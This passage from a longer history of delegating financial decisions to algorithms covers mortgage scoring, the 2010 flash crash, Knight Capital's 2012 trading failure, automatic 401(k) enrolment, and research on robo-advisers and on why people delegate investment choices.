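Loss of soft information is probably not the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested models on loans made between 2004 and 2016. The models' predictions for later loans were often poor, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost stopped. Machine-learning methods, which find patterns in data with less guidance from the analyst, also failed. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy, since identical applications can be followed by a boom in one year and a wave of job losses in another. Using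 data from both good and bad years generally made a conventional model more stable but did little to stabilise the machine-learning one.

Whatever the causes, the lenders who could have noticed the problem first had little reason to look for it. A finance company in 1965 kept its loans and saw the losses in its own accounts. Subprime lenders sold their loans to investors, who could typically return one only if it defaulted within three months, so later defaults were not the lender's concern.

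### Who was in control

In September 2008, as losses mounted, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a regulator Congress had created that summer, placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship. This gave the agency the powers of their directors and shareholders. Lenders still had to meet the two companies' terms, but the agency now had the final say over those terms, including which firm's credit score lenders could use.

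For a lender that sold its mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac in about 2006, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? The two buyers, which decide how much risk to accept. The government also sets them targets for lending to poorer households.
2. Who can change the rule? The buyers can change the thresholds and the software, and Fair, Isaac can change the formula behind the score. The lender can change neither. From September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency can direct the buyers.
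3. Who can override a single decision? The lender's underwriter can approve an applicant with a low score or a "caution", but has to justify it, and the buyer may make the lender take the loan back if the review broke the rules.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The lender can keep its loans if it can afford to fund them. Moving from one buyer to the other changes the software but not the credit score, and private buyers often wanted the same software. An applicant cannot take her records away from the credit bureaus.
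5. Who bears the loss? Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the loans they bought, and from 2008 the taxpayer, because the Treasury promised to cover their shortfalls. Investors bear it on private securities. Borrowers who default can lose their homes, and creditworthy applicants lose when a low score keeps them from getting a loan.

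## Trading algorithms, the flash crash and the Knight failure, 1998 to 2014

A mortgage underwriter who doubted a recommendation from Freddie Mac's software could take a day to look into it, but investors who handed their trading to programs had much less time to step in. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company's program sold $4.1 billion of futures in about twenty minutes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital built up positions in 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million.

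With most trading programs, the investor decided what to buy or sell, and the program determined when and where to trade.

### From the floor to the order book

For most of the twentieth century, people on exchange floors matched American trades. On the New York Stock Exchange, a specialist ran the auction in each share, and futures traders in Chicago shouted orders across a pit. Electronic markets replaced them with an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to trade. A limit order, which sets the worst price the investor will accept, stays in the book until someone trades against it. A market order trades at once with the best-priced orders in the book.

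The exchange's computer matches these orders by a fixed rule. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the rule for the E-mini, an electronic futures contract on the S&P 500 that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced in 1997. Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. A trader can therefore gain by being a fraction of a second faster than a rival.

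Two regulatory changes helped electronic trading spread to shares. In 1998 the SEC adopted rules that made it easier for electronic venues to compete with the exchanges. In 2001 American exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents, which cut the smallest possible gap between the buying and selling price from 6.25 cents to one. Traders then spread their orders over more prices, so fewer shares were available at each price and a large order used them up sooner.

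### How an execution algorithm works

Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares, and buyers have bid for 2,000 at $20.00, 3,000 at $19.99 and 5,000 at $19.97. A single market order would fill all three bids at an average price of about $19.98. If the fund had 200,000 shares to sell, the price would drop much further, and other traders who guessed that more sales were coming would lower their bids. Selling in small pieces gives new buyers time to arrive and hides how much the fund is selling.

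The CFTC explained in 2010 that execution algorithms usually aim for the best average price and often run without human intervention. A common method is to trade in proportion to the market's volume. An investor might tell the program to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the amount traded in the previous minute.

| Contracts traded in the previous minute | Contracts the program sells |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 540 |
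| 10,000 | 900 |
| 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 40,000 | 3,600 |

The rule is based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more selling. To sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume, the program needs about 833,000 contracts to trade in total. On the three days before 6 May 2010, an average of about 2.4 million E-mini contracts traded in each 405-minute main session, so the order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. At 40,000 contracts a minute, it would take about 21 minutes, even if the extra volume came from frightened traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

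The investor can also set a minimum price or a time limit, but an order that stops at a certain price may leave the fund holding investments it wanted to sell.

### What investors saved

Brokers promised institutions cheaper trades and less risk of revealing their plans. An institution can check whether its trades were cheaper by comparing the price when it decided to trade with the average price it got. The difference is called implementation shortfall.

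*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) provides some of the best evidence that programs lowered costs. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated the posting of its quotes for a few companies at a time, which made algorithmic trading easier in some shares before others. As algorithmic trading grew, the gap between buying and selling prices, called the spread, narrowed for large companies. The benefit for small companies was unclear.

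A saver who buys 500 shares at $40 each pays half the spread on each share, which totals about $16 if the spread is a sixteenth of a dollar and $2.50 if it is a cent. Some of this saving came from the switch to pricing in cents and would have happened without algorithms. Spreads matter less to a pension fund selling a million shares, because most of its cost comes from pushing down the price as it sells. The evidence that electronic trading cut costs is therefore stronger for small investors than for the institutions that bought the algorithms from brokers.

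### Similar funds sell together in August 2007

Some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors) used programs to choose shares as well as trade them. Many of these "quant" funds were market-neutral. They bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal amount of others, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. A fall in the whole market should then have cost them nothing.

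In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful quant funds had their largest losses ever. One newspaper reported that a fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7 per cent so far that month, one at Highbridge 18 per cent and one at Tykhe about 20 per cent. A Goldman Sachs fund lost over 30 per cent in a week. Yet on 7 and 8 August, when many of the losses occurred, the stock market as a whole barely moved.

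The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the winners, in proportion to how far each share's return was from the average. If four shares returned 3, 1, −1 and −3 per cent, then for every $100 of shares it buys, $75 goes into the worst performer and $25 into the second worst, and it sells short $75 of the best and $25 of the second best. The strategy makes money when a burst of trading pushes prices too far and they then come back. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as they do if a large fund is selling for days.

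This strategy lost heavily that week, which led Khandani and Lo to propose the "unwind hypothesis". They suggested that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to close a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps because it was short of cash after losses on mortgages. It sold shares that similar funds also owned and bought back shares they had also sold short, so those funds lost money too. Some of them then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same direction.

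Borrowing made this worse. Years of competition had reduced the profits from such strategies, so funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. A fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of its investors' money loses 16 per cent of that money if the positions lose 2 per cent.

In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to work out when the selling took place. They found selling on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30, and again from the open on Monday 6 August until one o'clock. From 8 August, firms that normally profited by taking the other side of such trades seem to have withdrawn. Prices recovered much of their losses on Friday 10 August, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the gain.

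Khandani and Lo stress that all of this evidence is indirect. In 2007 they wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the firms involved might not have known everything. Each manager could switch off his own program at any time, but he could not know how many others held the same shares. Portfolio insurers had been just as unaware of the total in 1987. In this case, stepping in was often more expensive than doing nothing, since a fund that could afford to leave its program alone, and did, would have recovered much of its loss by Friday.

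### The sell order of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the E-mini and spread to shares. The times below come from a joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 as prices fall |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the number that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
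| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices soon begin to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The Dow Jones average fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Press reports identified the seller of the futures as Waddell & Reed. To protect part of a $75 billion portfolio, the firm set its program to sell at 9 per cent of trading volume "without regard to price or time". According to the joint report, the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

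High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were among the first to buy, but they rarely hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by account, and found that the 16 most active of these firms normally did about a third of the trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower market makers, who also profit by buying from sellers and selling to buyers, held at most 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order to sell 75,000.

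The fast firms kept trading the same way as prices fell, so they soon resold what they had bought, including about 2,000 contracts just before the pause. Their trading also added to the volume that determined how fast the fund's program sold.

The pause came from a safeguard in the exchange's software. A falling price can set off a chain of stop orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a certain level. If the next batch would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, the software paused all trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded until an auction had set a new price. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a decision, so other programs probably placed most of the orders that ended the fall.

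CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the seller by pointing out that the order made up less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. But a share of total sales is misleading when fast firms sell the same contracts to each other again and again. Kirilenko and colleagues did a separate count of investors who ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The seller's program sold about 35,000, so buying and selling in the group would have been roughly in balance without it.

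Bad news from Europe had already made investors nervous that day. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with distorting prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. The fund's order was still probably the largest cause, and a price limit would have made that order much less harmful.

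Some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Market makers who had to quote a price but did not want to trade often bid a penny, and when the other buyers withdrew, some investors' market orders were filled at that price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but they set the 60 per cent threshold only afterwards. An investor whose shares had sold for 55 per cent less than their 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

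### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure of 1 August 2012 back to 2003.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
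2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of an order had traded, which had told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked his work.
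4. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.
5. At 9:30 the market opened, and orders for the new scheme turned on Power Peg on the eighth server.

If a customer wanted 500 shares, a working server sent small orders until it had bought 500, but the eighth server kept sending them even after the order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

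As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. No software connected the router to the limit, which the monitoring screen did not show. Because several kinds of trade ended up in the same account, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions came from.

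Knight had the authority to disconnect its own router, but it had no procedure that told staff when to do so. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that had been working properly, which turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute it failed to stop the trading. The share prices of 37 companies moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did over half the trading in them, so other investors gained or lost depending on which side of the trades they were on. In 2013 Knight merged with a rival, Getco. It paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

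### Where the broker sends the order

Even when nothing goes wrong, an investor leaves important choices to the broker. By 2012 the same American share traded on about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, and the broker decided which to use.

Most exchanges charge a fee to the trader who takes a waiting order and pay a rebate to the one who posted it. Brokers for small investors usually charge a fixed commission and keep the rebate, so they earn more by sending limit orders to the exchange with the highest rebate. That exchange also tends to charge the highest fee for taking an order, so traders who want to take orders go there last.

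Suppose an investor offers to buy at $20.00 and her broker posts the order on the exchange with the highest rebate. Sellers go first to an exchange that charges them lower fees, where others are also bidding $20.00. If only a few sellers come and the price rises to $20.05, the buyers on that exchange have their shares and she does not. If many come and the price falls to $19.95, everyone's order is filled, including hers. So she is more likely to get the shares when she would have been better off without them.

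Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016), in *Can Brokers Have It All?*, examined the routing reports of ten well-known American brokers for late 2012, which suggested that four of them routed orders to collect the highest payments. They then used an investment bank's records to compare identical limit orders waiting on two exchanges at once and see which filled first. The exchange with the lower fee did better in nearly every comparison. These pairs may have been unusual, because the bank's own program determined when an order went to both exchanges, but a broader sample of trades also linked higher rebates to worse results.

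Professional investors face a similar conflict when a broker owns a trading venue. In *Institutional Order Handling and Broker-Affiliated Trading Venues*, Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2019) followed 330 million institutional orders. Brokers that sent more orders to their own venues filled a smaller share of them and cost their clients more. In the version published in 2021, Anand and colleagues found the same pattern among orders where the broker had more discretion, so clients' preferences are unlikely to explain it.

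An institution can at least compare the results of several brokers, but a small investor sees only whether her order went through and has no record of what would have happened elsewhere.

### Races between fast traders

Once an order reaches an exchange, its price may depend on which trading firm is fastest. Suppose the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, jumps in Chicago. A market maker in New York tries to cancel its offer to sell an S&P 500 fund at the old price, while other firms try to buy before it can. The exchange handles one message at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first wins. Market makers expect to lose some of these races and charge everyone a slightly wider spread to cover the losses.

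*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the design of the market. As long as exchanges process orders one by one, firms will keep paying for faster cables and computers, however fast trading already is. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them all at one price, so that traders would compete on price instead of speed. Exchanges that sell fast connections have a financial reason to keep the current design.

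Public data rarely show which trading firms lost a race, so the cost of these races is hard to measure. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using London Stock Exchange messages, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample was 2.2 billion messages over 43 days in 2015 (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). Each large company's shares had about one race a minute. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and together made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

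Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005 per cent of the value they trade. That is $1 for a saver buying $20,000 of shares, much less than she gained from narrower spreads, but about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They think a design without races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper. Electronic markets can therefore have saved most investors money and still be more expensive than they need to be.

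### New limits on orders and prices

Regulators and exchanges responded to these failures with several new controls.

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires a broker to stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes or duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and checked that these worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself failed.

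A kill switch cuts off all of a firm's orders at once. After Knight's failure, exchanges began to offer switches that a broker could trigger manually or set to trigger automatically at a chosen limit. A switch would have saved Knight most of its loss if someone had been willing to use it. That decision is hard because a firm that disconnects during normal trading abandons its customers' orders and may be left with half-finished trades.

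In 2013 American stock exchanges introduced price bands, which stop trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, whereas the halts introduced after the 1987 crash apply to the whole market. The exchanges also banned penny bids and set out in advance how far a price must be from normal before they cancel a trade.

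Price bands would have prevented the worst trades of May 2010. They would have done less to stop Knight's router, which could have kept buying unwanted shares as long as prices stayed within the band. None of the new controls would have helped in August 2007, when each fund's orders were deliberate and within its limits. The controls also covered only some markets. US government bonds, whose prices jumped and fell back within minutes on 15 October 2014, traded without price bands.

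### Who was in control

For a pension fund that gave its broker's algorithm a large order to sell in 2014, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? The fund, which chooses how much to sell, how fast, and whether to set a lowest price.
2. Who can change the rule? The fund can change those settings. The broker writes the program and usually picks the venues, and each exchange sets its fees and decides whose order goes first.
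3. Who can override a single decision? The fund or the broker can cancel whatever has not yet traded, if they notice in time. An exchange can pause trading and cancel trades that are already complete.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The fund can use another broker for its next order, at little cost. It will still meet the same fast firms on most exchanges.
5. Who bears the loss? The fund bears the cost of a bad price. The broker pays for its own software errors, as Knight did, but investors who happen to trade at the distorted prices may lose as well.

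## Default retirement funds and robo-advisers, 2006 to 2022

Since 2006, millions of American workers have delegated the investment of their retirement savings to default funds by doing nothing, whereas a pension fund that uses its broker's algorithm chooses the broker and the settings. Other savers have answered a few questions online and let a robo-adviser choose their investments. Both groups can leave these arrangements without anyone's permission, so the two cases are a good test of how much that freedom matters.

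### Saving by default

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, in which a worker saves part of her wages, chooses among the funds on the employer's list and bears any losses. Until the late 1990s she usually had to sign up, pick a contribution rate and select the funds herself. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health and insurance company that began enrolling new staff automatically on 1 April 1998. It set their contributions at 3 per cent of pay and put the money in a money market fund, which is very safe but earns little. Staff could decline, or change the rate or the fund at any time. The table compares these new staff with people hired the year before.

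| After 3 to 15 months in the job | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff taking part | 37% | 86% |
| Same, in the pay group with the lowest share | 13% | 80% |
| Average contribution of those taking part | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Participants contributing exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |

Many more people saved, especially among the low-paid, but most of them saved at the rate the company had picked. Averaged over all new staff, contributions rose from about 2.7 per cent of pay (37 per cent of staff saving an average of 7.4 per cent) to 3.8 per cent (86 per cent saving an average of 4.4 per cent). This advantage may not last, because workers who have to sign up keep joining over time, and at an average of 7.4 per cent they overtake the automatic savers once just over half have joined. Before the change, 61 per cent of all eligible staff took part. This helps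 to explain a warning by Madrian and Shea, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), that automatic enrolment might reduce total savings within a few years.

Some of the new staff contributing 3 per cent would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculated that such people could make up only about 53 per cent of new staff, while 65 per cent contributed at that rate. The remaining 12 per cent would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Some staff kept putting off a decision, while others seem to have taken the default as the company's advice. Choi, Laibson and colleagues found the same pattern at three large firms in *For Better or For Worse*. Over 85 per cent of workers at those firms took part, and many stayed at a low default rate.

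The Pension Protection Act of 2006 made automatic enrolment much more attractive to employers. It overrode state laws that restricted deductions from wages without a worker's consent, and it rewarded plans whose default contributions rose over time. The Labor Department's 2007 rules also largely protected employers from liability for investment results if they put workers' money in an approved type of default fund. As with scorecards in the 1970s, the law gave institutions a reason to delegate that did not depend on performance.

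Target-date funds qualified as a long-term default, but money market funds did not. A target-date fund is labelled with the year in which the worker expects to retire, and its mix of assets follows a preset path towards that year. For example, it might hold 90 per cent in shares until the worker is about 40, then reduce them gradually to 50 per cent at 65. The employer can pick the right fund from the worker's date of birth alone, so the path takes no account of her spouse's pension, her debts or her health.

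Fund companies set different glide paths. In 2008, funds meant for people retiring in 2010 lost between roughly 9 and 41 per cent. A worker two years from retirement could lose several times as much as another retiring the same year because their employers had picked different fund companies.

Automatic enrolment is voluntary in that workers can refuse it by filling in a form, but most would probably not have made the same choice unprompted, since few of the earlier recruits chose 3 per cent. In practice the employer decides how much most new workers save and how they invest it. Many of them are still better off than if they had saved nothing. In 2022 Congress required most new 401(k) plans to enrol workers automatically from 2025.

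### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser asks for more information than a target-date fund does. Suppose that the saver from the first section brings it her $20,000.

1. **Questionnaire.** She gives her age, her income, what the money is for, when she will need it and how she would react to a loss.
2. **Risk score.** The program converts her answers into a score, and the score into a mix of assets. In her case the mix is 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds.
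3. **Portfolio.** It buys a few funds to match, mostly cheap index funds.
4. **Rebalancing.** If shares rise by 25 per cent and bonds stay level, she has $15,000 in shares out of $23,000. The program sells $1,200 of shares to return to 60 per cent. If shares instead fall by 20 per cent, it buys $960 more.
5. **Tax-loss harvesting.** If a fund that cost her $5,000 is now worth $4,000, the program can sell it and buy a similar one. She sets the $1,000 loss against a gain elsewhere, which saves her $150 at a tax rate of 15 per cent. But the new fund cost her only $4,000, so she may owe the $150 when she eventually sells it. The main benefit is often a delay in paying.

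Rebalancing involves buying shares after they have fallen, the opposite of portfolio insurance, which sold them. It tends to steady prices a little, provided clients let it continue during a crash.

The operator exercises most of its discretion in the second and third steps. The saver describes her attitude to risk, but the operator decides how many shares she should hold given that attitude and which funds to buy.

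Robo-advisers also differ in how many decisions they leave to the client. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, which combines human advisers with a program, assigns each client to one of five investment paths. An adviser explains the plan and can adjust it within set limits, and once the client agrees, the program trades for her. *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a German bank's robo-adviser that asks clients to choose between index funds, active funds and a mixture, and lets them replace any fund it suggests. In a French service for workplace savings, the program sets up the initial portfolio with the saver's consent. After that, it only sends her an e-mail when her investments have drifted too far from the plan, and she decides whether to act.

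### Whether clients did better

An early study by Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi examined an Indian broker's program that suggested a better mix of individual shares. According to Bianchi and Brière's summary in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (2024), the program helped investors who had owned too few different shares, but not those who were well diversified.

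In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus, who worked at Vanguard, compared the portfolios of more than 80,000 clients before and after they joined the company's hybrid service. These clients had previously managed their own investments.

| Average client | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds, share of wealth | 47% | 83% |
| International funds, share of wealth | 10% | 32% |
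| Cash and money market funds | 22% | 1% |
| Annual fund fees | 0.19% | 0.09% |

Clients' returns improved relative to the risk they took, mostly because the program lowered that risk by replacing individual shares and active funds with broad index funds. The clients who gained most had held a lot of cash, traded heavily or owned few index funds. The program made the trades itself, so these clients probably would not have changed their portfolios so much on their own.

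But the service also charged up to 0.30 per cent a year. With that fee added to the fund fees, the average client's costs roughly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.39 per cent. On the median portfolio of about $282,000, the increase was about $560 a year. Clients also got retirement planning and spent less time on investment decisions, which may have been worth the money. An investor who already held a few broad index funds was probably paying mainly for those extras. The study followed clients for three years at most, too short a time to say much about returns.

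Loos and colleagues studied 11,145 clients of the German robo-adviser. After joining, existing customers of the bank raised the risky share of their investments by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of about 45 per cent, and owned more index funds. The bank had contacted customers about the service at random times, and the effects were at least as strong among those who joined soon after being contacted. This makes it more likely that the program caused the change, and less likely that customers had been planning to change their investments anyway.

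Bianchi and Brière used the French service to measure how much savers lose by keeping control of their portfolios. They compared 14,635 subscribers with a sample of people who had begun to sign up and then dropped out. Subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year, net of fees. Some of the increase came from holding more shares, but about half came from the way subscribers adjusted their portfolios over time. If the program had made every adjustment, they would have earned only another 0.025 per cent a year, or less than €9 on the average balance of about €35,000.

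However, savers were less likely to follow the program's advice when markets fell in late 2018 and early 2020. Rossi and Utkus cite an experiment in which researchers offered German households unbiased investment advice and very few followed it. The French savers may have responded better because they had asked for the service and received specific alerts. Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data, but the finding does not obviously favour the company's business, since it suggests that full automation would add very little.

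### Why people hand decisions to a program

People don't decide whether to delegate to a program on accuracy alone. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen that the algorithm was more accurate. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

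A 2018 study found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. This suggests that a firm can win customers by giving them too little control to affect the result.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference. In their experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two sets of results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against algorithms mainly after seeing them make mistakes, while Logg's mostly had no record of mistakes.

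In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2019), Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues asked 550 Swedes to make 25 investment decisions with money at stake, then let them replace those decisions with a delegate's. Of those offered an algorithm, 37.9 per cent accepted, compared with 25.9 per cent of those offered a finance professional whose pay depended on the client's result and 16.9 per cent of those offered one on a flat fee. People evidently cared whether the delegate shared their interests.

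Trust in the delegate was the strongest predictor of delegation in all three groups. People who said they tended to blame others also delegated more, as did those who had made poorer decisions themselves. Delegators asked for somewhat more risk than they thought they had taken on their own, so some may have delegated because they lacked the nerve to invest as well as the skill.

Outside the experiment, the same people said they used professionals more than algorithms. This difference may be partly because the experimenters described their algorithm as maximising expected profit at the chosen level of risk. It could do this because the possible payoffs were known, which is never true of a stock market. A program does have the advantage of giving the same portfolio to everyone with the same score. In another version of the study, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) found that clients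 who asked human professionals for different levels of risk might receive similar portfolios.

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, tried to separate the motives by including some decisions that were pointless to delegate. In the trivial task, one option paid 100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and the other did the reverse, so no expert could improve on a guess. About half of the 589 participants still paid 10 pence or £1 to delegate the choice to an earlier participant. The share was about 11 percentage points higher for a complicated portfolio.

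Freer and colleagues conclude that many people delegate to shift blame, a term they stretch to include any reluctance to decide. This broader meaning is more convincing, because participants in an anonymous online experiment don't have to explain a loss to a boss or a spouse. Some participants may have clicked without much thought, but among the 57 per cent whose choices were consistent across the three tasks, about 30 per cent still delegated the trivial task.

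Participants also favoured investors who had been lucky. They could see each earlier investor's earnings, which depended mostly on chance, and a rating of how well that investor had chosen. When both were shown, the most popular investor, with about 30 per cent of the delegations, had a low rating but the highest earnings. When Freer and colleagues hid the earnings, almost nobody picked the low-rated investors. Savers who choose an active fund for its recent returns may be making a similar mistake.

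### What people do with an override

A pricing experiment shows that allowing people to override an algorithm can make delegation more popular but less effective. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play rival shopkeepers in pairs. Customers would pay at most 4 and bought from the cheaper shop. Some participants could use a program that had learned to charge 4 as long as the rival did, and to respond to a lower price by dropping to 1. If both shops used the program and did not override it, they shared the highest possible profit.

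People used the program 53 per cent of the time when they had to let it set every price for a whole game, and 82 per cent of the time when they could override it. In both groups, fewer people used it as they gained experience.

In the last of five games, the average market price was about 3.1 when participants had no program, 2.7 when they delegated fully to one, and 2.2 when they could override it. Participants used the override to undercut each other, which set off the punishments, and they were slow to return to the high price. Customers gained from the override, but the participants who had wanted it earned less. In the French savings plans, by contrast, ignoring an alert provoked no rival, so savers lost almost nothing by keeping control.

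Human contact can also keep people using a program. Vanguard's hybrid service assigned clients to human advisers according to workload, which allowed Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) to measure the advisers' effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. In ordinary markets, clients whose adviser had a good record of retaining people were about 23 per cent less likely to quit, and the adviser mattered even more when markets were turbulent. The program managed the portfolio in every case. Greig and colleagues conclude that clients mainly dislike dealing with an algorithm and feel unsure how good it is, and that a person can relieve both worries. This is valuable for a client who would otherwise sell in a panic, but it would also help to retain a client who had good reason to leave.

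### Schwab's cash and Wealthfront's fund

People who trust an operator enough to delegate decisions to it also give it room to pursue its own interests. From 2015, the broker Charles Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory or hidden fees. Schwab held part of every client's portfolio in cash at its own bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the client.

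The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) says Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab had found in its own analyses that, in most market conditions, holding that cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

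The cost to a client could easily exceed an ordinary fee. Suppose a tenth of a $20,000 portfolio is in cash that pays 0.1 per cent, while the rest earns 6 per cent. The client gives up about $118 a year, or almost 0.6 per cent of the portfolio, which is twice what Vanguard's service charged. If the bank lends the $2,000 at 2 per cent, it keeps only $38, so an open fee of that amount would have left the client much better off. Charles Schwab replied that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for holding cash. That exchange is fair only if clients know how much they give up. Schwab's disclosures now explain that it earns income from the cash.

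Wealthfront, an independent robo-adviser, had criticised rivals for selling their own investment products, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront creates in-house mutual fund to introduce risk parity strategy* (2018). In early 2018 it launched its own risk-parity fund. Risk parity means spreading risk, rather than money, evenly across types of investment. If share prices swing three times as much as bond prices, a simple version holds three times as much in bonds as in shares. Such a portfolio usually carries too little risk to earn much, so risk-parity funds often borrow, or use contracts with a similar effect, to enlarge it.

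Wealthfront (2018) presented its risk parity fund as one of several features meant to bring clients "higher after tax returns, net of fee". For many clients with at least $100,000, the company moved up to 20 per cent of their money into the fund unless they opted out. According to Zweig's *When Your Investing Robot Has a Mind of Its Own*, a Wall Street Journal column, the fund lost 9 per cent in its first four months while the program kept adding money to it. InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront risk parity fund accused of underperforming* reported that a similar fund from the investment firm AQR fell 2.55 per cent in roughly the same period. Wealthfront had told clients that its strategy beat AQR's in simulations of past markets. Aetna had also relied on simulated results to sell portfolio insurance in the 1980s.

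A few months is too short to judge an investment strategy, and Wealthfront said it remained confident. The way it enrolled clients is harder to defend. The fund charged 0.5 per cent a year, compared with an average of 0.15 per cent for the other funds in clients' portfolios, and the fee went to a Wealthfront subsidiary. After complaints, the company halved the fee within about two months, according to BloombergQuint's *Wealthfront Wants to Make Investing Complicated Again*.

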